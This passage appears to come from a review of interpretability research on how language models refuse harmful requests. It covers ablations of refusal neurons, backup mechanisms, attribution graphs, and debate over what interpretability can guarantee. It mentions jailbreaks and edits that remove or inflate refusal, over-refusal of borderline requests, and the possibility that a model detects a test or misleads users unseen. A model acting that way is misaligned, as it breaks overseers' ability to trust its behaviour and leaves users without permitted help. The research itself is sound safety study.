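Refusal involves the same kind of self-repair as the name task. Li and colleagues found a group of neurons, ablated it and searched again, then repeated the process once more. The first of these three searches found only 38% to 78% of the eventual total. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, saw the same pattern in sparse autoencoder features. Many features that mattered for refusal were inactive on ordinary harmful prompts and became active only when researchers suppressed earlier features. An attribution graph for such a prompt would normally omit these inactive features.

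Very different edits can also make a model refuse more. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used two attribution methods to find rows of weights that favored compliance with harmful requests, then set those rows to zero. The two selections overlapped by only 3% to 6%, but both increased refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal of requests about hate and crime rose to between 82% and 95%. The choice of rows mattered, since zeroing random rows in the same layers as one of the selections produced an average refusal rate of about 27%.

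These edits also made the model refuse more borderline requests that it should have answered (between 57% and 88%, up from 30%) and lowered its accuracy on a math test by 22 to 34 points. Eswar and colleagues say their test doesn't show that any set of rows is necessary or unique. The test also identifies what holds refusal back, which may be quite different from what produces it.

Other results look more like an AND node, which needs all of its inputs. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) found features in Gemma 2 2B whose loss could stop a refusal. In 182 altered versions of prompts that the model had refused, restoring a single feature to its original activity brought back the refusal in only 27 cases (14.8%). These features are necessary on the prompts where they are active, but usually not sufficient once altering the prompt has changed other parts of the computation.

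Refusal is therefore partly concentrated and partly diffuse. Many components produce a strong common signal, some of those components have backups, and refusal also has extra requirements that vary between prompts. A description of the common signal can predict much about ordinary refusals but still predict wrongly how a model will behave after someone has jailbroken or edited it.

### Tracing individual cases

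The studies so far look for parts that matter across many prompts. Attribution graphs instead trace a single response, which could help investigate a failure that has already happened. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reports that they can sometimes reveal worrying steps in a model's reasoning that its answer doesn't make clear.

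"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and the paper says that even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is a rough estimate for prompts of all kinds, so the rate for safety failures could be higher or lower.

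In the earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the intermediate step is real. But the graph also contained a shortcut to Austin that skipped the Texas step, so the two-step path was only part of the explanation.

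Their study of rhyming poems shows how hard it is to interpret a missing feature. In one poem, features for the rhyme word "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" at that position changed how the second line ended, while the same change at other positions had no effect. This is strong evidence that the model had planned the rhyme. However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

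The same doubt would apply to a search for deception. If researchers traced a model's answer and found no feature for misleading the user, the model might be honest, or the relevant activity might be in an error node. Similarly, if they found no feature for being tested, the model might still have detected the test. This matters because a model might behave better in a test than in normal use.

The disguised malware request mentioned earlier shows that this can happen with a safeguard. The model refused, but the error nodes in the graph by Ameisen and colleagues hid how it had recognized what the user wanted. That recognition is the important step for a safety researcher, because a slightly different disguise might prevent it.

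Interventions can confirm what a graph contains, but some of these checks are less informative than they look. To change a feature that writes to several layers, Lindsey and colleagues fix the activity in those layers at chosen values, so effects within those layers are certain to match the graph's direct effects. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

### How much assurance to expect

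Researchers disagree about what such explanations could ever guarantee. The most optimistic expect better tools to eventually reveal a model's dangerous mechanisms reliably enough for strong assurance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that something like an "MRI for AI" could exist within five to ten years. On this view, the unexplained part of a behavior will shrink as methods improve, and whatever remains will be harmless.

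The refusal direction gives this view some support. Researchers found it from a few examples, and it had a large effect on new requests in 13 models. If every safety-relevant behavior had such a signal, monitoring would be much easier. But to rule out a dangerous mechanism, researchers would also need to know that they had found all the relevant mechanisms, and the backups and the malware graph are evidence that they often haven't.

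In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that complex systems can have short mechanistic explanations. They compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model should have been enough. They also expect any compressed explanation to leave out edge cases, where risks often arise.

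The argument about size is strongest against an explanation of the entire model. An explanation of one behavior can be short even if the model is huge, as the refusal direction shows. The point about edge cases, which is a version of the argument from averages, has better support. The refusals that survived the removal of the mixed direction may be an example.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, and the components they found did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and the company gave this line of work lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". That seems too harsh, because several studies have correctly predicted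 the effect of changing a particular part of a model, though few have shown that this knowledge makes a deployed model safer.

They recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead of individual neurons or circuits. Refusal directions fit that advice well and have been easier to find and use than lists of neurons. But a description at this level loses detail too. When Joad and colleagues added directions for 11 kinds of refusal, the model refused at similar rates whichever one they used, so the rates didn't show most of the differences between them.

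Neel Nanda, a co-author of the single-direction study, argued in 2025 that interpretability is valuable as one imperfect check among several. On this view, even an incomplete sparse explanation is useful if it reveals some problems that other tests miss. Finding a mechanism for deception would be a serious warning, but failing to find one would be weak evidence of safety, and developers would still need to test the model's behavior and monitor its use.

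The evidence from refusal fits this position best. Interventions have confirmed many of the mechanisms researchers found, but few studies can show that nothing important is missing. The studies also use too few prompts to reveal rare failures. For example, if a safeguard worked on all 512 test prompts in the study by Siu and colleagues, it could still fail on about one request in 170.

A more optimistic conclusion would require researchers to ablate everything they had found, search again and find nothing, then confirm on jailbreak prompts that the safeguard was gone. The repeated search by Li and colleagues comes closest to this, but in Gemma 4 31B it found 64 neurons in the first round, 29 more in the second and another 30 in the third and final round.
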